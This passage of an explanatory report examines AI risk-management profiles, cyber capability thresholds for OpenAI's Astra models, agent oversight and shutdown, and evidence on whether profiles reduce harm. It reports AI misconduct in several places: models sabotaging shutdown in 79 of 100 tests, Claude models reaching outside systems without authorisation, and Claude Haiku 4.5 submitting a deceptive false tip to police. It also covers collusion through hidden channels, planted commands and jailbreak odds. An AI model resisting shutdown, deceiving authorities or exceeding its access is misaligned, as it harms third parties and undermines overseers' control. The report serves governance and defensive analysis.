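| OpenAI, "High": automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Yes |
| OpenAI, "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Probably, on the second alternative. One simulated network can't establish the first |
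| Meta: automatically breaks into a corporate network with best-practice security, quickly or far below the black-market price | Very nearly. Zero Energy follows many best practices, though perhaps not all |
| Magic: cuts an expert's cost of breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | Unknown, because there is no human cost to compare |
| Raman and colleagues: can help to create novel or highly sophisticated attacks | Yes |
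| Raman and colleagues: changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop | Unknown, because the network had no defenders |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Tests on real software are more mixed. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for cyber risk, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category.

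The results are also a good reason for a margin of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy and its successor succeeded in every completed run, so a developer relying on this network alone would have had no warning. There were earlier signs on easier tests. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had got all the way through a small, weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. A threshold at that level would have given developers and defenders several months to prepare.

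OpenAI did treat uncertainty cautiously. In August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. This is like comparing the upper end of a range with the limit. It released the model in September to paying ChatGPT users and through its programming interface, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. SecurityWeek reports that the full cyber abilities were not widely available at launch and the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyber tasks.

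Whether the release was acceptable depends mainly on how reliable those safeguards are. If each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can suspend the account of anyone who keeps trying. Still, Raman and colleagues think some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because attackers could bypass nearly all of those available in early 2025. By that rule, both Astra models exceed the threshold.

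There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's approach, since defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. That case would no longer hold if OpenAI published the weights. But nobody has used AISI's results to estimate a yearly probability of serious harm, so neither OpenAI nor its critics can show whether the remaining risk is below a limit like the one in the blackout example.

OpenAI also made the decision itself. According to Constantin, AISI finished testing an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. The public saw the results only in December. For a limit set from outside the company to work, a regulator would need such results before the launch and the power to delay it.

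## Extending profiles to AI agents

An AI agent plans and carries out tasks with limited human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Most agents run on general-purpose models, so developers can use the Berkeley profile for those models as a starting point. But guidance that focuses on the model leaves out much of what makes an agent risky.

### What changes when a model can act

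People who write guidance for chatbots can usually assume that somebody will read an output before acting on it. If a chatbot drafts a bad email, the user can delete it, but an agent with access to the mail server may already have sent it. Reviewing every action in advance is rarely practical. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, one hour of the agent's work takes five hours to check.

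Testing the model alone also misses weaknesses in the rest of the system. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, describes an example in guidance it wrote with American and other allied agencies. A company gives a purchasing agent far more access to email, contracts and financial systems than it needs. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, takes over the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because these actions appear to come from a trusted agent doing its job.

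Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. Suppose five agents each do one step of a task and get it right 98% of the time. If none of them checks the others' work, the task goes wrong about one time in ten, although each agent looks reliable when tested alone.

Tests before release can cover only a small part of what an agent may do later. Over ten steps, an agent with 20 tools can use them in more than 10 trillion sequences. The company may add tools after the tests, and the web pages the agent reads change every day. ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation.

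### The Berkeley profile for agents

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. Five of its six authors, including lead author Nada Madkour, had also worked on the general-purpose profile by Barrett and colleagues. The new profile covers single agents and groups of agents. It organises its advice by AI RMF outcome, so a reader can look up Manage 2.4 to find out what switching off an agent involves.

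*UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), an article in the digital advertising trade publication PPC Land, describes the framework in detail but often presents its voluntary recommendations as requirements.

Madkour and colleagues grade autonomy on six levels under the Govern function, from L0, where a person controls the system directly, to L5, where the agent runs by itself and the user only observes. Oversight should increase with the level. Agents at L4 and L5 need an emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and a system for managing permissions by role.

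Autonomy is different from authority, which is what an agent has permission to do. Suppose the water utility from the earlier example replaces its pump monitor with an agent. If the agent runs alone all night but can only read sensor data, it can't do much damage. An agent that can stop pumps could cut off a district even if it asks a technician before every step, because the technician might approve a bad request without reading it. The utility would therefore be unwise to rely on the autonomy level alone. Madkour and colleagues deal with authority separately, through policies on which decisions an organisation delegates, which tools an agent may use, and whether the agent may set its own sub-goals.

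They also divide the work among companies and end users. Developers should build in defences for planning and tool use, and suppliers should be open about the risks in a workflow. Buyers should put safeguards for agents in their contracts and require suppliers to disclose the level of autonomy. End users have to review an agent's requests for approval.

The profile adds risks under the Map function that hardly arise with a model that only answers questions. The table, based on PPC Land's account, separates the risks of a single agent from those of a group of agents.

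| Subject | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| False information | The agent publishes a mistake on an outside website | Other agents take the mistake as fact and build on it |
| Privacy and security | The agent's memory holds personal data that later leaks | A malicious instruction spreads between agents like a computer worm |
| Incentives | The agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly | Agents rewarded only for beating one another learn to sabotage their rivals |
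| Loss of control | The agent copies itself, acquires resources or interferes with its own shutdown | Agents collude, perhaps through hidden channels |
| Speed and scale | The agent acts faster than people can respond | Agents that passed their own tests cause harm together |

Under Measure, Madkour and colleagues want evaluators to test groups of agents together and compare the results with single agents doing parts of the same task. Evaluators should also test the agents under worse conditions, such as when part of the system fails or a deadline is close. For security, they should first examine the fixed-rule protections outside the model, then the model's own resistance to malicious instructions. The utility could test its agent with two dead sensors and a maintenance request containing a hidden command to ignore alarms.

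### Oversight, permissions and shutdown

The Manage function has the longest guidance on losing control of an agent. Madkour and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for routine actions, human review for anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee for the most critical issues. Another AI system, which they call a "guardian agent", can do some of the monitoring where the stakes are lower.

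How well this works depends on how many actions people have to review. If the utility's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and the monitor flags 1% of them, staff have 20 to review. If it flags 20%, they have 400, and will probably start approving them without much thought. A guardian agent can reduce the load, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent it monitors if both run on the same model.

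The profile also has checkpoints under Map 3.5, the outcome on human oversight. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a person steps in after a set period without supervision, a set number of calls to other software, or a request outside the agent's scope.

Madkour and colleagues apply the same principle of least privilege to permissions as NIST's security controls do. They recommend splitting complex tasks between agents, so that an attacker who takes over one agent can do less. They also recommend that a person approve any communication an agent sends outside the organisation.

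Logs should automatically record an agent's interactions with systems, tools and data. PPC Land notes that comprehensive logs can amount to constant surveillance of the people who use the agent. Madkour and colleagues therefore want organisations to log only what they need for safety, security and accountability, encrypt it, and limit how long they keep it. They also suggest identifiers that link an agent's actions to a real person or company.

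Logs help mainly after the event, so Madkour and colleagues combine them with live monitoring. Automatic alerts should tell the right people about malfunctions, near misses and unauthorised decisions. An agent that goes outside its authorised scope or crosses a risk threshold should be shut down automatically, with a manual method as a last resort. Before restarting it, the organisation should find out what went wrong and decide what to fix.

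Manage 2.4 is harder to achieve for an agent than for the old pump monitor, because the agent may be halfway through a job when it stops. Suppose the utility's agent has taken a pump out of service for repair but hasn't yet started the standby pump. Shutting the agent down at that point would leave the station with no pump running. Madkour and colleagues allow for partial shutdowns that restrict some of an agent's abilities. The utility could block new repair jobs while a simple controller starts the standby pump, then switch the agent off.

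### Controls that an agent might get around

The Stanford article calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents. But its author argues that the controls work only if the agent leaves them intact. Even an agent that isn't malicious can interfere with a shutdown if being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal. The article notes that Madkour and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests.

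The author makes three other objections. A checkpoint may come after the agent has made the important decisions. Stopping one agent may not stop others it has given parts of the job. Fixed permissions are a poor fit for an agent whose scope changes as it works. The author prefers controls that check each action before the agent takes it, and promotes a set of 48 controls from a rival framework.

The Berkeley profile already has several controls of this kind. PPC Land reports that Madkour and colleagues recommend treating an agent as untrusted when its reasoning isn't transparent enough, confining it with strict external limits, and checking its plans before it carries them out. A well-placed external limit works without the agent's cooperation. For example, the utility can keep the passwords for its pumps on a separate server and issue temporary access that expires after ten minutes. When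 the utility stops renewing that access, neither the agent nor any agent it has delegated work to can operate the pumps.

This reply doesn't fully answer the critique, because external limits can have flaws too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. The Stanford author's controls would have the same weakness, because a filter that blocks forbidden actions can also be misconfigured. An organisation therefore has to test its barriers, and preferably have more than one.

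### Federal and industry guidance for agents

The federal government has so far concentrated on security and technical standards for agents, and has not published an AI RMF profile for them. On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. In NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the center gives wide adoption as an aim alongside security, and worries that people will hold back if agents are unreliable or can't work with other systems. The initiative has three parts:

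- industry-led standards, and American leadership in the international bodies that write them
- open-source protocols through which agents can work with one another
- research on the security and identity of agents

Some reports said NIST would also produce an interoperability profile, which would presumably help agents from different companies work together. NIST didn't mention one at the launch or, as of March, on its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) page, and none had appeared by early December. Interoperability alone would not make agents safe, since even agents that communicate perfectly can pass on a malicious instruction.

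NIST has made more visible progress on identity, which means establishing which agent is acting and on whose behalf. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper released in February, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST staff followed with two blog posts, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. By contrast, NIST's planned security control overlays for agents had not reached a public draft.

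The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC, CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and Britain is further along. The agencies published it on 30 April as "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services" (NSA, 2026). They treat agents as part of ordinary cybersecurity, so their guidance isn't an AI RMF profile either.

The agencies' advice is more cautious than Berkeley's. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad access. They also advise organisations to consider whether a repetitive task is worth doing before automating it. In one of their examples, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates because they require a restart, which leaves the system open to attack.

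The agencies also recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and a place in a trusted registry, and refusing access to any agent not listed there, TechInformed reports. According to Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, organisations should combine the logs from a group of agents, including their reasoning and tool use, into one that people can read, so that the group is easier to follow.

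The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has taken a third approach by drafting its own agent profile of the AI RMF. A company that says it follows "the agentic profile" should therefore specify which profile and version it means.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

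Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), 81 days after the model sent it. The tip had been marked as spam, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Landymore (2026) writes in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the model posed as someone who might know something about the case.

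Anthropic disclosed this type of behaviour two days after telling the police, along with cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases the company had identified had minimal real-world impact. The company also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

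The Berkeley profile and the April guidance were already public when the model sent the tip. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators of highly capable agents. Several provisions in these documents are relevant to the case, though some would have made little difference.

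| Provision | Where it appears | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves outside communications | Berkeley profile | Prevents the tip, if the reviewer reads the form |
| The agent gets only the access it needs | Berkeley profile, ASD's ACSC, NIST, NSA and CISA | Prevents the tip if the browser can read pages but can't submit forms |
| The agent can visit only approved websites | NIST, NSA and CISA | Prevents the tip, but rules out choosing pages at random from the whole web |
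| Automatic alerts | Berkeley profile | Could cut detection from two months to minutes |
| Activity logs | Berkeley profile, ASD's ACSC | Let the company find the tip, once somebody looks |
| An identifier linking the agent to its owner | Berkeley profile | Lets the police contact Anthropic immediately, if they can see it |
| A channel for outsiders to report incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Little, because the police had no way of telling whom to contact |
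| Emergency shutdown | Berkeley profile | Little, because submitting a form takes seconds |
| Coordination with affected parties | NIST, NSA and CISA | Shortens the time between detecting the tip and telling the police |

The capability thresholds in the previous section would not have helped, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and filling in a web form takes no dangerous ability. The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks might not have helped either, because trying out tasks on random web pages seems harmless if nobody expects one of the pages to belong to a homicide unit.

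Detection took most of the 81 days, so an automatic alert would have saved the most time. But an alert for unexpected behaviour might have missed the tip, because submitting forms is a normal part of web tasks. A fixed rule would have been more reliable. Anthropic could have held every form addressed to an outside organisation until a person had checked it. If a test on 10,000 pages produced 300 forms and each took a minute to check, the work would take five hours. For many experiments, saved copies of the websites would be safer still, because a form submitted on a copy doesn't reach anybody.

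Searching the logs afterwards is much harder. After the security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for similar cases. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one per minute would have needed more than 75 working years. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. A search for break-ins can easily miss a false tip, because the model did nothing technically unusual.

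Anthropic had also announced changes to its containment and monitoring in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, about six weeks after the tip. Better monitoring can catch the next false tip quickly, but finding an old one still requires searching past logs for the right kind of behaviour.

The tip also may not count as an incident under the October practices. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on an agent, including implicit ones. Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks and carry them out, so a company could argue that the instructions covered submitting the form. The better reading is that an instruction to try out websites doesn't include permission to mislead the police. But the meaning of "significant" is also open to dispute, and the agencies list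 severity scores as future work. A company that read the definition narrowly might not record the tip, let alone report it. It would be safer to treat any false statement to a public authority as an incident, whatever its effect.

In this case Anthropic had both built the model and run the experiment, so it was clear who should tell the police. With a customer's agent, the customer may hold the logs while the developer understands the model's behaviour, and each can assume that the other will report the problem. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. Until that work is done, a customer's contract with the developer should specify who notifies outsiders and how soon, for example within 72 hours of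 finding the problem.

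## Whether profiles reduce risk

No study showing that an AI RMF profile reduces harm had surfaced by early December 2026. Profiles may still work, because hardly anybody has tried to find out. The case for them rests on four premises:

1. General outcomes, like those in the AI RMF, leave organisations with too much to decide.
2. A profile settles those decisions, or at least narrows them down.
3. Organisations then follow the profile.
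4. Following it reduces harm.

All four premises have to hold for a profile to reduce risk. A precise profile does not help if companies ignore it, or if they follow its advice and the advice makes no difference. The evidence is strongest for the first premise and weakest for the last.

### Do general outcomes leave too much undecided?

Both hospitals in the earlier example followed the AI RMF correctly, although one tolerated ten times as many missed emergencies as the other. The framework therefore leaves a lot for organisations to decide, which matters because many seem to struggle with these decisions.

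EY (2025) asked senior executives which controls suit five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. EY sells advice on AI, and executives can leave the choice of controls to specialists, so these results may overstate the problem. But people who work on AI governance report similar difficulties. More than 670 people in 45 countries answered the spring 2024 survey behind the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), and more than half named a lack of tangible metrics as a problem in reporting on AI governance. In the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), knowledge gaps are the most common obstacle to responsible AI, at 59%.

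A profile can supply metrics and suggest controls, but a company needs staff to read it, so some of these gaps call for hiring or training rather than a profile.

### Testing the Berkeley profile on released models

Some profiles give more specific guidance than others. The Berkeley group advises testing again before the compute used for training more than triples, while the State Department warns against "undue" risks but leaves readers to decide which risks are undue.

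Barrett and colleagues tried out version 1.0 of the Berkeley profile on four already released models: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They rated how far each model's developer had fulfilled each step of the guidance as High, Medium or Low, or as Unclear where they found too little information. They published their reasons in an appendix, and later repeated the exercise on newer models for version 1.1.

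They concluded only that the ratings could help illustrate what the high-priority steps mean for real systems, and stressed that they had used only public information. They were also judging finished models from the outside, whereas the profile is for developers to use while they build.

The exercise is some evidence for the second premise, since nobody could rate a developer against completely vague guidance. But the raters had also written the guidance, so they knew what they meant by it. A better test would have two outside teams separately rate the same four models on all nine steps, for 36 ratings per team. The guidance would be fairly clear if the teams agreed on 32 of them, but developers would probably also read it in different ways if the teams agreed on only 15.

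Public documents can also be misleading. Suppose one developer spends three months testing whether its model can help make chemical weapons and publishes nothing, while another spends two days and publishes a detailed account. An outsider would have to rate the first Unclear and might rate the second High. The Unclear rating avoids treating silence as failure, but it doesn't show which model is safer.

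According to Stanford HAI, the average score on an index of developers' transparency rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Nearly all leading developers publish their models' results on tests of general ability, but few publish results on shared tests of safety or fairness.

*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a more recent outside assessment of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic received the highest grade, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The index can separate careful companies from careless ones, but it doesn't test whether a profile reduces risk. Anthropic did well partly because of its transparency, so a company can probably raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does.

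These ratings can't show whether a profile changes what developers do. The first four models came out before version 1.0, so a High rating for one of them means the developer took a step without the finished profile.

### How many organisations follow the guidance?

The best available figure comes from a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, in which 33% of responding organisations cited the AI RMF as a regulatory influence on their responsible AI practices. ISO/IEC 42001 was cited by 36%, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by 60%. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports a sample of about 500 organisations, surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026.

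This does not mean that a third of organisations use the AI RMF, because "influence" could mean anything from working through all 72 subcategories to borrowing one definition for a policy. The respondents were also responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, so they were more likely than most managers to know the framework. The AI RMF first appeared in the results in 2025, so there is no trend yet.

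Other surveys measure the use of frameworks less directly. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), familiarity with most major standards was only 14% at small companies. A company has to know of a framework to follow it deliberately, so this suggests that use by small firms is low. In the survey by Fuelle and Sentinella, 77% of organisations were working on AI governance, but that could mean following any framework or none.

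Organisations also don't always carry out the policies they adopt. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap* reports that 87% of surveyed organisations had formal AI governance principles or policies, but only 22% thought these worked well in practice. Another 56% said they had good structures but executed them inconsistently.

A question about one specific safeguard, shutting down an AI system, is more useful. In 2026 the professional association ISACA polled more than 3,400 people in fields such as IT audit and security (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly, and 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. The process they were asked about is close to Manage 2.4, the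 outcome on switching off a system. The other 88% may include respondents whose organisation has a written process but never tests it, and respondents who didn't know. Still, an organisation that has never practised a shutdown has little reason to think it can do one quickly.

No survey figure on the use of any AI RMF profile had been found by early December 2026. Claims about adoption that don't name a survey are best ignored. The third premise is therefore largely untested for profiles, and the evidence on AI governance in general is not encouraging.

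### Does following a profile reduce harm?

The closest comparison is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2014, nine years before the AI RMF. In 2020, GAO examined whether it had improved the protection of critical infrastructure. The federal agencies responsible for the 16 sectors had not reported on sector-wide improvements, so GAO concluded that the extent of any improvement would remain largely unknown until they did. The systematic review *Cybersecurity and the NIST Framework*, which covers studies published from 2015 to 2024, describes the framework as widely recognised but unevenly adopted and identifies gaps in the empirical evidence.

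The evidence for the safeguards themselves is better. Research on ordinary cybersecurity has found that companies with more security controls are less likely to suffer a breach. This gives some support to profiles, but only if they lead companies to add controls rather than just write more policies.

Counts of AI incidents can't show whether profiles reduce risk. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. But people were also using more AI, and the database relies partly on what journalists choose to cover, so the total could rise even if every company that followed a profile became safer.

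Surveys of companies have the opposite problem, because they find too few incidents. McKinsey found that about 8% of organisations reported any, or about 40 in a sample of 500. Organisations with clear responsibility for AI governance averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those without. But the scale measures an organisation's practices, not how many people its AI systems harm.

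A fair test would compare similar organisations with and without a profile. For example, a trade body could help a randomly chosen half of its members to follow a new profile this year and the other half next year. If 8% of members normally have an incident each year and the profile cuts this to 6%, the study would need about 2,550 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the profile cuts the rate to 4%, about 550 in each group would be enough.

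It would be much easier to measure something that happens more often. The trade body could hold surprise drills and time how long each member takes to switch off an AI system. If the profile raised the share that passed from 12% to 30%, fewer than 80 organisations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Faster shutdown is fairly directly connected to less harm, though the two aren't the same. If a faulty agent makes 100 wrong payments an hour, stopping it after ten minutes instead of six hours would reduce the total from 600 to about 17, provided that somebody notices the fault.

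For a sector profile, researchers could count the harm itself. Hospitals could count the sepsis cases their software misses, and water utilities could count pump failures that came without warning. They would have to start counting before adopting the profile to have something to compare the results with.

### Voluntary guidance that companies assess themselves

A company can adopt a profile, skip the expensive parts and still rate itself well. It can also drop the profile when its managers change. Barrett and colleagues made this point about voluntary commitments in general, citing the upheaval in OpenAI's leadership in late 2023 as a sign that such commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' support.

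Making profiles compulsory would solve only part of the problem, because a company can fill in a compulsory form as carelessly as a voluntary one. Outside checks would help more. For example, an insurer or a large customer could ask to watch a shutdown drill without waiting for a law. But many of the outcomes in the AI RMF concern culture and responsibilities, which are harder to check in a single visit.

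### One company, three profiles

Suppose a lender buys a general-purpose model, trains it further on its own records and uses it to answer customers' questions about loans. The financial sector's framework applies because the company is a lender. NIST's Generative AI Profile applies because the model writes text, and parts of the Berkeley profile apply because the lender has changed the model. All three are voluntary, but the lender's business partners might ask about any of them.

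| Subject | Financial framework | Generative AI Profile | Berkeley profile | What would cover all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory (Govern 1.6 in all three) | List where the firm uses AI | Record data origins, known problems and the underlying model's version | Repeats the Generative AI Profile and adds nothing of its own | One list with extra columns |
| Oversight (Govern 3.2 in all three) | Provide human supervision | Define acceptable uses, collect users' feedback and anticipate threats | Repeats the Generative AI Profile and refers to its own advice on roles | One policy on who supervises the assistant and what it should refuse to answer |
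| Incidents (Manage 4.1, Manage 2.4 and Govern 2.1) | Respond to incidents | Have a process for escalating them | Report serious faults and near misses to the model's developer | One procedure with a longer list of people to notify |

The lender doesn't have to do everything three times. Most of the extra work is reading the documents and finding where they agree. The common numbering helps with the inventory and oversight, but not with incidents, which come under a different outcome in each document.

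Some overlap is intentional. Barrett and colleagues say their profile doesn't provide everything an industry might need, and suggest combining it with guidance for the sector. They also assume the reader has separate guidance on ordinary cybersecurity, which would be the lender's fourth document. A large bank can assign somebody to reconcile them all, but a small lender would do better to start with the financial framework and use the other two only for subjects it covers poorly.

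### Authors from the industry

Banks helped write the financial framework, and hospitals and technology companies belong to the coalition behind the main health guidance. Organizations that help write a profile may leave out anything that would cost them too much. University authorship doesn't entirely remove this problem, because Barrett and colleagues based their guidance partly on what leading companies were already doing, such as publishing a list of possible misuses, as OpenAI did for GPT-2.

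Developers can't dismiss such advice as impractical, because some of them have already followed it, but a useful safeguard that no company has tried is less likely to be included. The retrospective test of GPT-4 is also slightly circular, since OpenAI's earlier practices had helped to shape the guidance. People who bear the risk, such as borrowers and patients, are well placed to notice what is missing, so a profile is more credible if they helped to write it and its authors published the objections they raised.

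### When the base framework changes

The White House has instructed NIST to remove references to diversity from the AI RMF. This could affect every profile that cites Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity.

Under Govern 3.1, Barrett and colleagues recommend that a "demographically and disciplinarily diverse team" identify a model's risks. They list the departments that should take part, from security and legal to marketing and sales. They also suggest adding social scientists and historians, who may see how a model could affect society. Under Govern 3.2, they cover acceptable uses, user feedback and threats.

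If NIST only rewords Govern 3, readers can still match these entries to the framework. If NIST deletes it, a company using the new version will have no reason to look them up, and would miss the advice on historians and security staff as well as on demographic diversity.

Renumbering would be worse, because readers could confuse two steps without noticing. Govern 4.2, on telling others about a model's risks, is one of the Berkeley profile's nine minimum steps. If Govern 4 became Govern 3, that step would become Govern 3.2. A customer who read that a developer had completed "Govern 3.2" could not tell whether the developer had disclosed its model's risks or written a policy on acceptable uses.

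This is easy to prevent. NIST could retire old numbers instead of reusing them, and companies could record the version next to each number. The Berkeley profile also works with ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk, so its advice doesn't depend entirely on NIST. But somebody still has to update each profile. The Berkeley group could update its own, but nobody is likely to update the State Department's archived human rights profile.
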